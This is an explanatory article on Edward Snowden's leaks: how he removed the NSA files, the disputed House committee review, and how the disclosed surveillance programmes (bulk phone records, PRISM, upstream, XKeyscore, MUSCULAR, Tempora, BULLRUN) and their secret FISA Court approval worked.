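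The committee also listed measures that would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. They included disabling USB and disc drives for staff who did not need them, and requiring two people for any copying to removable storage, which he had evidently been able to do alone. In his memoir, he says he carried the files out past the guards on tiny memory cards, sometimes inside a Rubik's Cube.

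### From administrator to analyst

Booz Allen Hamilton sent Snowden to training sessions near the NSA's headquarters and then placed him in Hawaii in late March or early April 2013. Reuters described him as a system administrator there too, but the committee gave his title as SIGINT development analyst. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications. The *Guardian*, citing a book by its reporter Luke Harding, said Snowden took the new job because it gave him even greater privileges.

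The analyst job gave Snowden access to more documents, and he took many of them. But his new desk did not have a hybrid computer. According to the committee, he went back after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away, to get the files out. His new job gave him no reason to go there.

To leak a file, an insider needs permission to open it and a way to carry it off. Snowden's new job gave him permission to open more files, and he could still carry them off because nobody had cut off his access to a workstation he no longer needed, a lapse that was among the easiest in the case to prevent.

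### Did he take his colleagues' passwords?

In November 2013 Reuters reported that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him their logins and passwords. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) pointed out that the claim came from a single unidentified source. Snowden denied it in an online question-and-answer session in January 2014, writing, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers," according to BuzzFeed News.

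The following month Ethan Bauman, the NSA's director of legislative affairs, gave congressional staff a more specific account in *Congressional Notification* (2014). He wrote that a civilian employee had admitted to the FBI on 18 June 2013 that he let Snowden use his PKI certificate, a digital ID that servers use to verify who is requesting a file. The employee knew that the NSA had denied Snowden this access. According to Bauman, the employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge and gained still more access. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to leak anything. He lost his clearance and resigned in January 2014.

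Bauman said the NSA had also implicated a contractor and a member of the military and had barred both from its premises, but he did not say what they had done. The House committee later wrote that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for their credentials.

The employee's admission is good evidence that he lent his certificate, because he was confessing to something that ended his career. The capture of the password is less certain, because the employee did not know it was happening and Bauman did not explain how the NSA knew. If Bauman was right, Snowden's denial was false in at least one case. But nobody has produced public evidence for 20 to 25 victims, and when Snowden referred to an "army", he was responding more directly to that claim than to the story of one colleague.

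An administrator's rights also had limits. The NSA had refused Snowden access to some files, and a check on each user's certificate kept him out of them until a colleague did him a favour.

### How far to trust the House report

All 22 members of the committee, Republicans and Democrats, signed the review. They published a summary in September 2016 and the full text, with redactions, that December. Barton Gellman attacked the summary within days in a commentary for The Century Foundation. As he said himself, he was not a neutral critic, because he was one of the journalists who had received the files, but he had checked some of the records.

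The summary gave six examples to support its description of Snowden as a habitual liar. Gellman called four of them false and a fifth hard to believe. The committee said Snowden left the Army because of shin splints, not broken legs as he claimed, but Gellman had seen Army papers with a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shinbones. On the disputed high-school diploma, Gellman had seen the Maryland test report, which showed that Snowden scored 3,550 when he needed 2,250.

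The committee softened some of its claims in the full text. Besides the footnote on the diploma, it included one conceding that untreated shin splints can turn into stress fractures. In the summary, the committee accused Snowden of doctoring his CIA performance evaluations, but in the body of the review it said only that he modified the evaluation software "by manipulating the font". That is much closer to Gellman's version, in which Snowden found a security hole, got his supervisor's permission to demonstrate it, and changed the page's appearance but not its content. The committee republished the summary without correcting it.

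The summary was also careless with evidence about Russia. It quoted a Russian parliamentarian as conceding that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow. According to The Intercept, Snowden replied that the broadcaster NPR had cut the man off before he could say he was speculating.

Some of the charges hold up better. Snowden called himself a "Senior Advisor" on a résumé when he was a system administrator, and even emptywheel accepted the complaint about the résumé. Gellman agreed that Snowden had lied to his supervisor about needing medical treatment. The claim that he stole the answers to an NSA hiring test remains unsettled. The committee's source was a magazine interview with the agency's deputy director, and Gellman doubted that an experienced engineer would have needed help with an exam given to new military recruits.

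The technical passages deserve more trust than the character sketch. They cite an NSA study of how Snowden removed the files, and they are broadly consistent with the memoir he wrote three years later. However, Snowden wrote the memoir while facing criminal charges, which gave him reason to be selective. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, also argued that he misrepresented how the NSA's collection programmes worked.

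### Touched, copied and handed over

Figures for the number of documents involved range from tens of thousands to 1.7 million, depending largely on whether they count files Snowden touched, copied or handed over. A file is *touched* when someone opens it or a program requests it, which a server log may record. It is *copied* when a duplicate reaches storage that the person controls, and *handed over* when somebody else receives it. The NSA could use its own records to investigate which files Snowden had touched or copied, though copying was difficult to trace because the logs had not recorded everything he did. To learn what he had handed over, the agency relied largely on what journalists published or said.

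| Documents | What the number describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million or slightly more | Files officials first believed he had accessed or taken | The Guardian and other press reports |
| About 1.5 million | Files officials believe he removed from two networks | House Intelligence Committee |
| About 200,000 | Files officials believed the media had by June 2014 | A senior intelligence official |
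| About 58,000 | The *Guardian*'s own holding | *What happened to the Snowden archive* |
| About 50,000 | The archive whose keys Poitras and Gellman received | *What happened to the Snowden archive* |
| Fewer than 1,500 | Files the press had published or cited by August 2016 | Calculated from the committee's percentage |

The highest figure was originally a worst-case estimate. Techdirt's *Pentagon Report That Supposedly Shows How Much Harm Snowden Caused* objected that the figure was based on the assumption that Snowden had taken everything he touched and given it all to reporters. Senior officials had said something close to this. Gellman quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" every document he could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded.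 In testimony quoted by emptywheel (2014), Clapper went from what Snowden had "accessed" to what he had "scraped" and then "potentially made off with", all in one sentence.

By June 2014 the government had tried to reconstruct the files as they were when Snowden copied them, and had lowered its estimate from 1.77 million to about 1.5 million. Clapper told the columnist David Ignatius that "a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down" (*Snowden's impact being reassessed*, Lawrence Journal-World). A senior official said Snowden had probably downloaded the 1.5 million. Two years later the committee wrote that he had "removed" or "stolen" them. Officials may have found better evidence by then, but they blacked out the passages that might show it.

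The committee's total excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Nobody choosing files by hand would have wanted them.

The committee's most damaging claim was that the vast majority of the files had nothing to do with privacy. That is probably true of the 1.5 million files that a program had collected in bulk. But it doesn't show what share of the journalists' files concerned surveillance, and it is even weaker evidence about the few they published.

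Snowden's defence has a similar weakness. He said in June 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed. Evaluating 50,000 documents at one minute each would have taken more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. In Schneier on Security's *Snowden Ten Years Later* (2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled reading a small part of the archive in Brazil and finding mostly weekly reports, slides from status meetings and complaints about backlogs. Snowden may have checked that the collection as a whole served his purpose, but he left much of the selection to the journalists. In Hong Kong, he gave Ewen MacAskill the GCHQ files and told him to decide what was appropriate to publish.

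### The handover and what became of the archive

Encryption slowed Snowden's first attempts to contact journalists. To send an encrypted email, he needed the recipient's public key, a code that locks the message so that only the recipient can open it. Greenwald had no key, and Snowden could not find one for Laura Poitras. On 11 January 2013 he wrote anonymously to Micah Lee, a computer security specialist, to ask for help reaching her (Lee, 2014).

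On 31 March, about when he started at Booz Allen, Snowden sent Poitras a link to an encrypted file called *astro_noise*. She downloaded it but had no key. On 10 May he posted a box from Hawaii to Jessica Bruder, a journalist in Brooklyn who had agreed to accept a package without knowing what it held. She passed it unopened to another writer, Dale Maharidge, who gave it to Poitras five days later. The keys to the main archive, which Snowden had named *Pandora*, followed on 21 May.

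Snowden worried that the project depended on Poitras and urged her to give copies of the files to other people. She gave out three that month. One went to Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, with instructions to give it only to Greenwald, and only if he asked in person. The other two recipients have not been publicly identified. Maharidge also kept a copy. The holders may be unable to read their copies, because the files are probably encrypted.

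The copies made it hard for any government to recover the material. On 20 July 2013, under pressure from the British government, three *Guardian* executives destroyed the computers that held the paper's London archive while two GCHQ technicians supervised. Copies survived elsewhere, and the paper went on publishing documents until February 2014.

*Der Spiegel* published its last documents in January 2015, and the *New York Times* and ProPublica published theirs that August. The Intercept, which Greenwald and Poitras had helped found, kept publishing until 2019, when it closed its archive in March and released a final batch on 29 May. According to *What happened to the Snowden archive*, no news organisation had published another document from the files by September 2026. Greenwald said in 2019 that he and Poitras each still had a full copy. Poitras said in 2022 that the files contained a vast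 amount of significant unreported material.

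## What surveillance did Snowden's documents reveal?

Snowden's documents described many programmes, which differed in where the data came from, whether the NSA had chosen a target before collecting it, and how much of it belonged to Americans. Early news stories sometimes blurred these differences. The government later declassified a good deal about two programmes, the bulk collection of telephone records and PRISM, so their workings are well documented. For most of the others, the main evidence is still the leaked slides and what officials told reporters.

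### Bulk telephone records

The first story, on 5 June 2013, was about a FISA Court order to Verizon, one of the largest American telephone companies. Judge Roger Vinson had signed the order at the FBI's request, according to Firstpost's *Privacy is dead*. From 25 April to 19 July 2013, Verizon's business-services arm had to give the NSA its records of every call within the United States, or between the United States and abroad, "on an ongoing daily basis". Other companies received similar orders, and the court renewed them about every 90 days.

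The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), is the fullest description of what the NSA did with the records. PCLOB is an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch, and its members had access to classified files. The records were metadata and did not include customers' names, though the government could find a name through a directory or a subpoena.

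Before sending call records to the NSA, the phone companies removed the data on which cell tower a phone had used, and NSA staff checked that they had done so. The area code of a landline could still indicate roughly where a caller was. EFF, the digital-rights group, was wrong when it wrote that the Verizon order also gave the NSA each phone's location.

It is less clear how many Americans the programme covered. PCLOB wrote that the programme collected the call records of most Americans. Two weeks later the *Washington Post* reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was collecting less than 30 percent of the country's call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

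The NSA kept the records in a database for up to five years. An analyst had to start each search from a "seed", usually a telephone number. Before the search, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's orders. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, which was the first hop. The analyst could go on to the contacts of those numbers (the second hop) and the contacts of those contacts (the third). The software blocked any further hops.

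PCLOB showed how fast this grows with an example in which every number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared:

- First hop: 75 numbers
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The analyst would see the complete calling records of the 5,625 numbers at the second hop, because finding the third hop means looking up everyone those numbers had called. For most of the 421,875 numbers at the third hop, the analyst would see only their calls with second-hop numbers.

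Real queries would usually have reached fewer people than this, since friends tend to call the same people. A busy number, such as an airline's, would have increased the reach by linking thousands of strangers, but NSA technicians could remove such numbers from the data.

In late 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically on every approved seed and keep the results in the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they did not suspect that the number they entered was linked to terrorism. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches, though other agency rules may have. The NSA used nearly 300 seeds in 2012, and PCLOB calculated, using the assumptions in its example, that the store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. That is close to an upper limit, because it also assumes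 that no two seeds led to the same people. Even so, the strict rule for approving seeds did much less to protect people two or three hops away.

### How PRISM worked

PRISM collected the content of communications, starting from a chosen target. The best public account, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), uses the example of John Target, an invented foreigner who discusses terrorism through an American email service.

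An NSA analyst first receives a lead about a target, perhaps from an informant or an earlier interception. The analyst then needs a "selector", a specific email address or telephone number that the target uses. A selector cannot be a name or a keyword such as "bomb". Next, the analyst has to check several sources to establish that the target is not an American and is outside the United States, and cite the documents that show where the target is.

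The analyst also had to identify the foreign power or territory that the intelligence was expected to concern. NSA policy required an explanation of why the target was worth monitoring, but it was typically no longer than a sentence. PCLOB thought this brevity made the reason for choosing a target harder for outside reviewers to check than the target's location. Two senior analysts had to approve each request. The FISA Court approved only the general procedures and the categories of intelligence, so no judge saw the target's name.

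PCLOB found that analysts had to resolve any conflicting evidence about whether a target was foreign before targeting them, and that the test was not 51 percent confidence, as the *Washington Post* had reported. In 2013, the Justice Department reviewed a year of targeting decisions and found that 0.4 percent had led the NSA to monitor an account whose user was an American or in the United States at the time.

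The email company would already have received a directive, a written order from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence that compelled it to help. A company could challenge a directive in the FISA Court. Yahoo fought a similar demand under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and complied in 2008 after it lost. The FBI sent Target's address to the company on the NSA's behalf, and the company then had to hand over messages to and from that address until the government told it to stop.

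The data returned depended on the service. According to the slides, it could include emails, photographs, stored files, and voice and video chats. Government technicians checked that the company had sent only the data requested. The NSA received all of it, and the CIA and the FBI could get copies of some of it.

The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013. Many more people had messages in the collection, including Americans who had written to a target. Under their own rules, the agencies could search the stored messages for a particular American's communications.

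### The "direct access" error

According to The Week's *Is the NSA PRISM leak much less than it seems?*, the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* initially reported that PRISM gave the NSA "direct access" to the servers of nine companies. They had a reasonable basis for this, because an NSA slide described PRISM as "collection directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple.

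Facebook, Apple and Yahoo immediately denied giving the government direct access to their servers. Google said it had no "back door" for the government, and Microsoft said it handed over customer data only in response to a binding legal demand. The *Post* then withdrew its statement that the companies "participate knowingly" in the programme, according to Nextgov's *What Did Tech Companies Know About the NSA* (2013).

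The version of the story in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post*, a collection of the paper's winning work, still opens with the claim that the NSA was tapping into central servers. Further down, the reporters suggest that the slide's author may have been imprecise. They cite another classified report, which describes NSA staff sending instructions to "equipment installed at company-controlled locations" rather than to the companies' own servers.

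On 8 June the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, issued a fact sheet, which appears in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). He said PRISM was an internal government computer system and that the government did not "unilaterally obtain" information from company servers. Clapper's testimony to Congress that March gives reason to doubt his account, but PCLOB later examined the programme independently and described the same arrangement, in which the government sends a selector and the company has to hand over the matching communications.

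The slide is easier to understand alongside another that the *Guardian* published on 8 June, which contrasted PRISM with collection from cables. The phrase "directly from the servers" seems to have described where the data originated, not to have meant that analysts could log in and browse the servers.

In March 2014, the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, told a PCLOB hearing that the companies had known about the collection. Some reports misread this as evidence that the companies had lied in 2013. Techdirt's *Don't Fall For Misleading Story Being Spread By NSA* pointed out that the companies had denied direct access, which De had not alleged. Apple's statement that it had never heard of PRISM is also believable, because the name was the NSA's own and a directive did not have to mention it.

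The error was still being repeated in 2015, when an adviser to the European Union's top court wrote that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data". Swire (2015), an American law professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group, disputed that description. Correcting the error leaves open whether PRISM was acceptable, since the NSA could still obtain the private messages of tens of thousands of people without individual warrants.

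### Upstream collection

PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702 in 2011. The rest came from upstream collection, in which the companies that run the main cables and switches of the American internet had to help the NSA intercept communications. Upstream collection let the NSA obtain messages between people who used foreign email services, which it could not compel to cooperate.

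Equipment on the cables first tried to filter out traffic with both ends in the United States, then scanned the rest for selectors. Only traffic that passed both tests went into government databases. In 2011, the NSA was acquiring about 26.5 million internet "transactions" a year this way. Only the NSA could see the raw results.

Upstream collection reached further into the communications of people who were not targets, partly because the NSA also took messages "about" a target. It could acquire an email between two people who were not targets if the text contained a target's email address.

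The other, technical reason was that the NSA acquired every message in a transaction if any one of them contained a selector. A transaction is a bundle of data that travels together, and it can contain several messages, as when a webmail page loads part of an inbox. About a tenth of transactions contained several messages, and the FISA Court estimated that at least 1.3 million of these a year belonged to users abroad who were not targets.

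The filters meant to exclude domestic traffic also made mistakes, because an email between two Americans can pass through a foreign server. The government conceded that up to 0.197 percent of the single messages it acquired could be wholly domestic, which could mean tens of thousands of messages a year. According to PCLOB, the court misunderstood the programme for more than two years because the government did not explain the bundles at first.

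### XKeyscore

XKeyscore was a search tool, so calling it a surveillance programme in its own right is a little misleading. Savage (2024), in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, describes it as software for searching data the NSA has already collected, including data it collects in bulk abroad. According to a 2008 presentation, XKeyscore had more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. An analyst could send one query to many of them at once.

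According to *XKeyscore* (Greenwald, 2013), an analyst could find someone's emails by typing their email address into an online form, with a time period and a justification, and then choosing which results to open. Nobody had to approve the search beforehand. An analyst who did not know the person's address could search by keyword, language or browser type, or list the internet addresses of everyone who had visited a particular website.

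The system took in so much data that it usually kept content for only three to five days and metadata for 30 days. In one 30-day period in 2012, it held at least 41 billion records. Analysts could move anything interesting to other databases, one of which kept it for up to five years.

Snowden's best-known claim, that from his desk he could "wiretap anyone" if he had their personal email address, rested partly on XKeyscore. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called this a lie. Snowden was right that the software did not stop an analyst from entering an American's address, but the law prohibited such a search without a warrant. "Anyone" was also an exaggeration, because XKeyscore could find only messages that had crossed a point where the NSA or a partner was collecting data, and could not read strongly encrypted ones.

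The NSA replied that it limited access to staff who needed the tool and that it could audit every search. Snowden said that reviewers seldom questioned searches and, when they did, usually asked for a fuller justification. The public record does not show how well the audits worked. PCLOB finished a study of XKeyscore in 2020, but the declassified version is so heavily redacted that Savage found nothing new in it. According to EFF, board member Travis LeBlanc objected that his colleagues had not properly examined the legal authority for collecting the data that XKeyscore searched.

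### MUSCULAR

The companies truthfully denied giving the NSA direct access, but they did not know that the agency was also taking their data without requesting it. In October 2013 the *Post* reported that the NSA was doing this through MUSCULAR, a program it ran with Britain's GCHQ.

Google and Yahoo store copies of users' data in several countries so that a failure in one place does not destroy it. They kept the copies up to date over private fibre-optic cables. Users' connections to Google were encrypted, but the traffic between its data centres was not. An NSA analyst's sketch of the point where Google removed the encryption included a smiley face.

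The two agencies copied the traffic from these cables at undisclosed points outside the United States and stored it in a GCHQ buffer that held three to five days' worth. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters kept what the agency wanted and discarded the rest, such as the output of Google's web-indexing program. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, MUSCULAR sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, or about six million a day. The records ranged from metadata to video and the text of messages.

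MUSCULAR did not require a FISA Court order because the NSA collected the data abroad under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that sets out the intelligence agencies' basic powers. The NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. That was a poor assumption about Google and Yahoo users, because the companies moved Americans' email between continents for their own convenience. The number of Americans whose messages the NSA kept is unknown.

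### Tempora

Tempora was a British programme that the *Guardian* revealed on 21 June 2013. Many of the cables between Europe and North America come ashore in Britain, and GCHQ attached probes to them with help from the companies that ran the cables. By 2012 the agency had tapped more than 200 cables and could process the data from at least 46 at a time.

GCHQ first discarded bulky traffic of little value, such as film downloads. It stored the content of the rest for three days and the metadata for 30, so analysts could see what a person had done before anyone suspected them. They searched it with about 40,000 selectors chosen by GCHQ and 31,000 chosen by the NSA, which had 250 analysts working on the material.

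In 2015 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee confirmed that GCHQ intercepted communications in bulk, which the government had not previously admitted. The committee said that the agency could intercept only a small percentage of the channels that make up the internet, and that analysts looked at a tiny fraction of what it collected. Some readers had taken Snowden's documents to mean that GCHQ read everything on the internet.

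### BULLRUN and the weakened random number generator

On 5 September 2013, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported on BULLRUN, the NSA's effort to defeat encryption. The NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a related project to influence the design of commercial products. The documents described ways around encryption, such as obtaining keys, hacking the computers at either end and inserting weaknesses into products and standards. They did not show that the NSA could break all encryption.

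The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, published in 2006. Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies *P* by *s* to produce its next secret number.

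Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can recover the point *sQ* from one output by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which yields the next secret number. They can then predict all of the generator's later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007 but did not claim that anyone knew *d*. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and become the standard's sole editor. The proof is incomplete because nobody has published *d*, but no innocent explanation for the choice of points has won much support among cryptographers.

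A weakness like this can also help other spies. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator with another, presumably to read the traffic.

### Americans' data and foreign espionage

People who agree on how these programmes worked often disagree about whether Snowden should have revealed them. The case for revealing each programme depends largely on whose communications it collected.

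| Programme | Where the data came from | Intended targets | Americans' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | American phone companies | Terrorism suspects and their contacts | Yes, mostly domestic calls |
| PRISM | American internet companies | Selected foreigners abroad | Messages to or from targets |
| Upstream | Cables in the United States | Selected foreigners abroad | As with PRISM, plus messages about targets and some domestic messages |
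| MUSCULAR | Private cables abroad | Foreign intelligence targets | Yes, in unknown amounts |
| Tempora | Cables landing in Britain | Foreign communications, from Britain's point of view | Yes, in unknown amounts |

XKeyscore could search Americans' messages wherever the underlying collection included them. BULLRUN potentially affected anyone who used a weakened product.

The telephone records programme was the clearest case of domestic surveillance. Some files, by contrast, described ordinary espionage. One showed how the NSA used an email from the wife of Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative, to help the CIA find and kill him in Pakistan in 2012. The *Post* published the story but withheld many details of such missions at officials' request.

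The monitoring of German Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, which *Der Spiegel* revealed in October 2013, was also foreign espionage. The magazine had seen what appeared to be an NSA database entry listing her number as a target since 2002, before she became chancellor. The White House said it was not monitoring her and would not do so in future, but did not deny having done so in the past. German prosecutors dropped an investigation in 2015 because they could not prove the case in court.

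Snowden may not have been the source of that entry. *Der Spiegel* did not attribute it to him, and Electrospaces lists it among leaks that probably came from someone else. But one of his files, published in 2014, included Merkel on an NSA list of 122 foreign leaders.

Critics of Snowden argue that Congress pays the NSA to spy on foreign leaders and terrorists, so exposing this revealed no wrongdoing. His defenders reply that foreigners have a right to privacy too, and that an ally's leader is not an enemy. Foreign surveillance is also harder to separate from domestic surveillance than the critics suggest. For example, the NSA was gathering nearly five billion records a day on the location of mobile phones around the world, including the phones of Americans travelling abroad.

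Snowden told Barton Gellman that he valued intelligence but opposed "omniscient, automatic, mass surveillance". That objection is a reason to reveal the telephone records programme, MUSCULAR and Tempora, whatever the nationality of the people monitored, but it gives little reason to reveal how the NSA tracked Ghul, whom it had singled out as a member of al-Qaeda.

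## How was the surveillance approved in secret, and what was Congress told?

FISA Court judges had approved the telephone records programme every few months since 2006, and the intelligence committees of Congress knew about it. The judges relied on an interpretation of Section 215 that almost nobody else could look up.

Critics call this secret law, meaning a binding but secret interpretation of a public statute. Under ordinary operational secrecy, people do not know whose phones the police are tapping, but they do know that police can tap a phone with a warrant, and they can campaign against that rule if they dislike it. People could also read Section 215, but they could not tell from its wording that the government was using it to collect most Americans' call records.

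Officials had a serious reason for secrecy, because explaining why a court allowed bulk collection would have revealed that the collection existed. But the secrecy also meant that voters could not debate whether the government should be allowed to collect data in bulk.

### How every phone record became "relevant"

By 2006 Section 215 required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation. The law excluded "threat assessments", preliminary inquiries that FBI agents can open without specific facts. The 1998 version was much narrower and required specific facts suggesting that the person whose records the FBI wanted was a foreign power or its agent.

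In a memorandum of 23 May 2006, quoted in the federal appeals court opinion *United States v. Moalin* (Berzon, 2020), the government admitted to the FISA Court that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But analysts could trace a terrorist's past contacts only if the records were already stored, so the government argued that all of them were relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

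The court agreed the next day. It had accepted a similar argument in 2004, when Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata under another part of FISA. Many judges then renewed the telephone programme, dozens of times in all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. PCLOB found that none of them wrote an opinion explaining how the programme satisfied Section 215 until August 2013, after the leak.

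The Second Circuit's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, sets out both sides' arguments. The government compared Section 215 to the powers of a grand jury, a panel that investigates crimes and can demand documents. Judges enforce those demands if there is a reasonable possibility that the category of material will produce something relevant. Judges had let one grand jury obtain more than two years of records of every money order over $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City, although most of the customers were presumably innocent. In another case, they had let investigators demand at least seven years of a doctor's patient files.

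The Second Circuit replied that each of those demands concerned a particular investigation and a limited period. The telephone orders had no such limits and covered calls not yet made. In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organisations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them, which in practice meant relevant to counterterrorism in general.

Section 215's exclusion of threat assessments also counted against the government. An FBI agent without specific facts could not use the section to look into one person, yet the NSA was using it to store nearly everyone's records before any inquiry had begun. The government's theory of relevance would also have covered medical, financial and email records. PCLOB had pointed out that if records become relevant because the government can search them all, its legal power grows whenever its computers improve.

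The critics had the better argument. In the grand jury cases, investigators were allowed to collect many useless records to find a few useful ones, but they already had an investigation to compare the records with.

### The FISA Court before 2013

The Chief Justice chose the court's 11 members from sitting federal trial judges, for terms of up to seven years, without a Senate vote. In mid-2013 John Roberts had chosen all 11, and Republican presidents had appointed ten of them to the federal bench. Critics saw a bias towards the government, though the two judges who criticised the NSA most harshly, Reggie Walton and John Bates, were both Republican appointees.

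A bigger weakness was that the court normally heard only from government lawyers. A single judge normally considered each application, with help from the court's legal staff. Phone companies could challenge orders, but none had challenged one for bulk records before the leak. The Second Circuit thought they had little reason to, since the law protected them from liability if they complied and the privacy at stake was their customers'.

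Robert Sack, one of the three Second Circuit judges, illustrated what an opponent can contribute with the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The trial judge, Murray Gurfein, seemed unsympathetic to the newspaper during the public part of the hearing. He began to change his mind in the closed part, when the newspaper's lawyers pressed a government witness to say which passages would do harm and why. Sack acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because those lawyers had already read the documents, whereas the people whose records the NSA wanted did not know that a case existed.

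Critics also called the court a rubber stamp because it had refused only 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. The 11 refusals don't include applications that the government changed or withdrew after the court's staff objected. Walton, then the presiding judge, told the Senate in October 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over the previous three months. Judges rarely refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps either. The approval rate is also a poor measure of how much surveillance the court allowed, because an order for one suspect's phone and an order for all of Verizon's call records each count as one approval.

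### The violations of 2009 and 2011

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the FISA Court that the NSA had been breaking the rules on searching telephone records. Each day the agency compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. It could lawfully use only numbers that met the reasonable-suspicion test, but just 1,935 of the 17,835 on the list had met it, according to an order by Walton (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The daily comparisons had gone on since the programme's earliest days.

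Walton asked who had known and raised the possibility of holding officials in contempt. The U.S. government (2009) conceded that the NSA had inaccurately described the alert list to the court, but asked him to leave the programme in place. The NSA said it had thought the restriction applied only to records already in its archive, an explanation Walton said strained credulity.

Lawfare describes other violations, in which analysts without the necessary training searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realising they were searching the restricted database. The NSA's fixes failed twice. On 2 March Walton concluded that the agency had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had never worked properly. He required it to get the court's approval for each search except in life-threatening emergencies, but he let it keep collecting the records. In September the court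 let the NSA approve searches itself again.

Bates's opinion of 3 October 2011 concerned the bundles of messages that the NSA had been taking through upstream collection. He wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe", as Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated 'Misrepresentation' in Secret FISA Court* reported. He ruled that the agency's procedures for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He counted this as the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

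The government had 30 days to correct the problem or stop that part of the collection. It wrote stricter procedures, Bates approved them on 30 November, and the collection continued without interruption.

The court depended on the government to report its own errors, and the alert list had operated for more than two and a half years before the judges learned how it worked. In the system's defence, the government did report its errors, and the judges criticised the NSA and forced it to change its practices.

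The public learned of these rulings much later. In July 2012 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, got officials to declassify a statement that the court had once found some Section 702 collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The government released Bates's opinion in August 2013 and Walton's order that September. Congress later pushed for more openness, though a court ruling from March 2026 remains unpublished.

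### What members of Congress knew

The intelligence and judiciary committees received regular classified reports on surveillance under FISA, but most members of Congress knew much less. Before each vote to renew Section 215, in 2010 and 2011, the government gave the intelligence committees a classified paper describing the telephone programme. In 2010 any member of Congress could read it in a secure room for a limited time, but could not bring staff or discuss the programme with them afterwards. In 2011 the Senate committee again shared the paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with the rest of the House. About 90 representatives had joined the House that January, so most of them had never been offered either paper.

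The government later argued that Congress had accepted its reading of Section 215 by renewing the section unchanged. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because many members of Congress had not known about the programme and nobody could debate it in public. Interest groups that object to a court's reading of a statute can normally ask Congress to rewrite it, but here no such group knew about the reading.

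Wyden did know, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. During the May 2011 debate on renewal, he warned the Senate that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Senator Mark Udall of Colorado gave similar warnings. The Constitution would have protected them from prosecution if they had described the programme on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished them. The public could tell from their hints that a secret interpretation existed, but did not learn enough to challenge it.

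### Clapper's testimony

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, denied in 2012 that the agency held dossiers on millions of Americans. Wyden thought the word "dossiers" could mislead people, so he sought a clearer answer at a public hearing on 12 March 2013. He asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." He added that the NSA might sometimes collect such data inadvertently. The answer was false, because the NSA's telephone programme collected such data deliberately.

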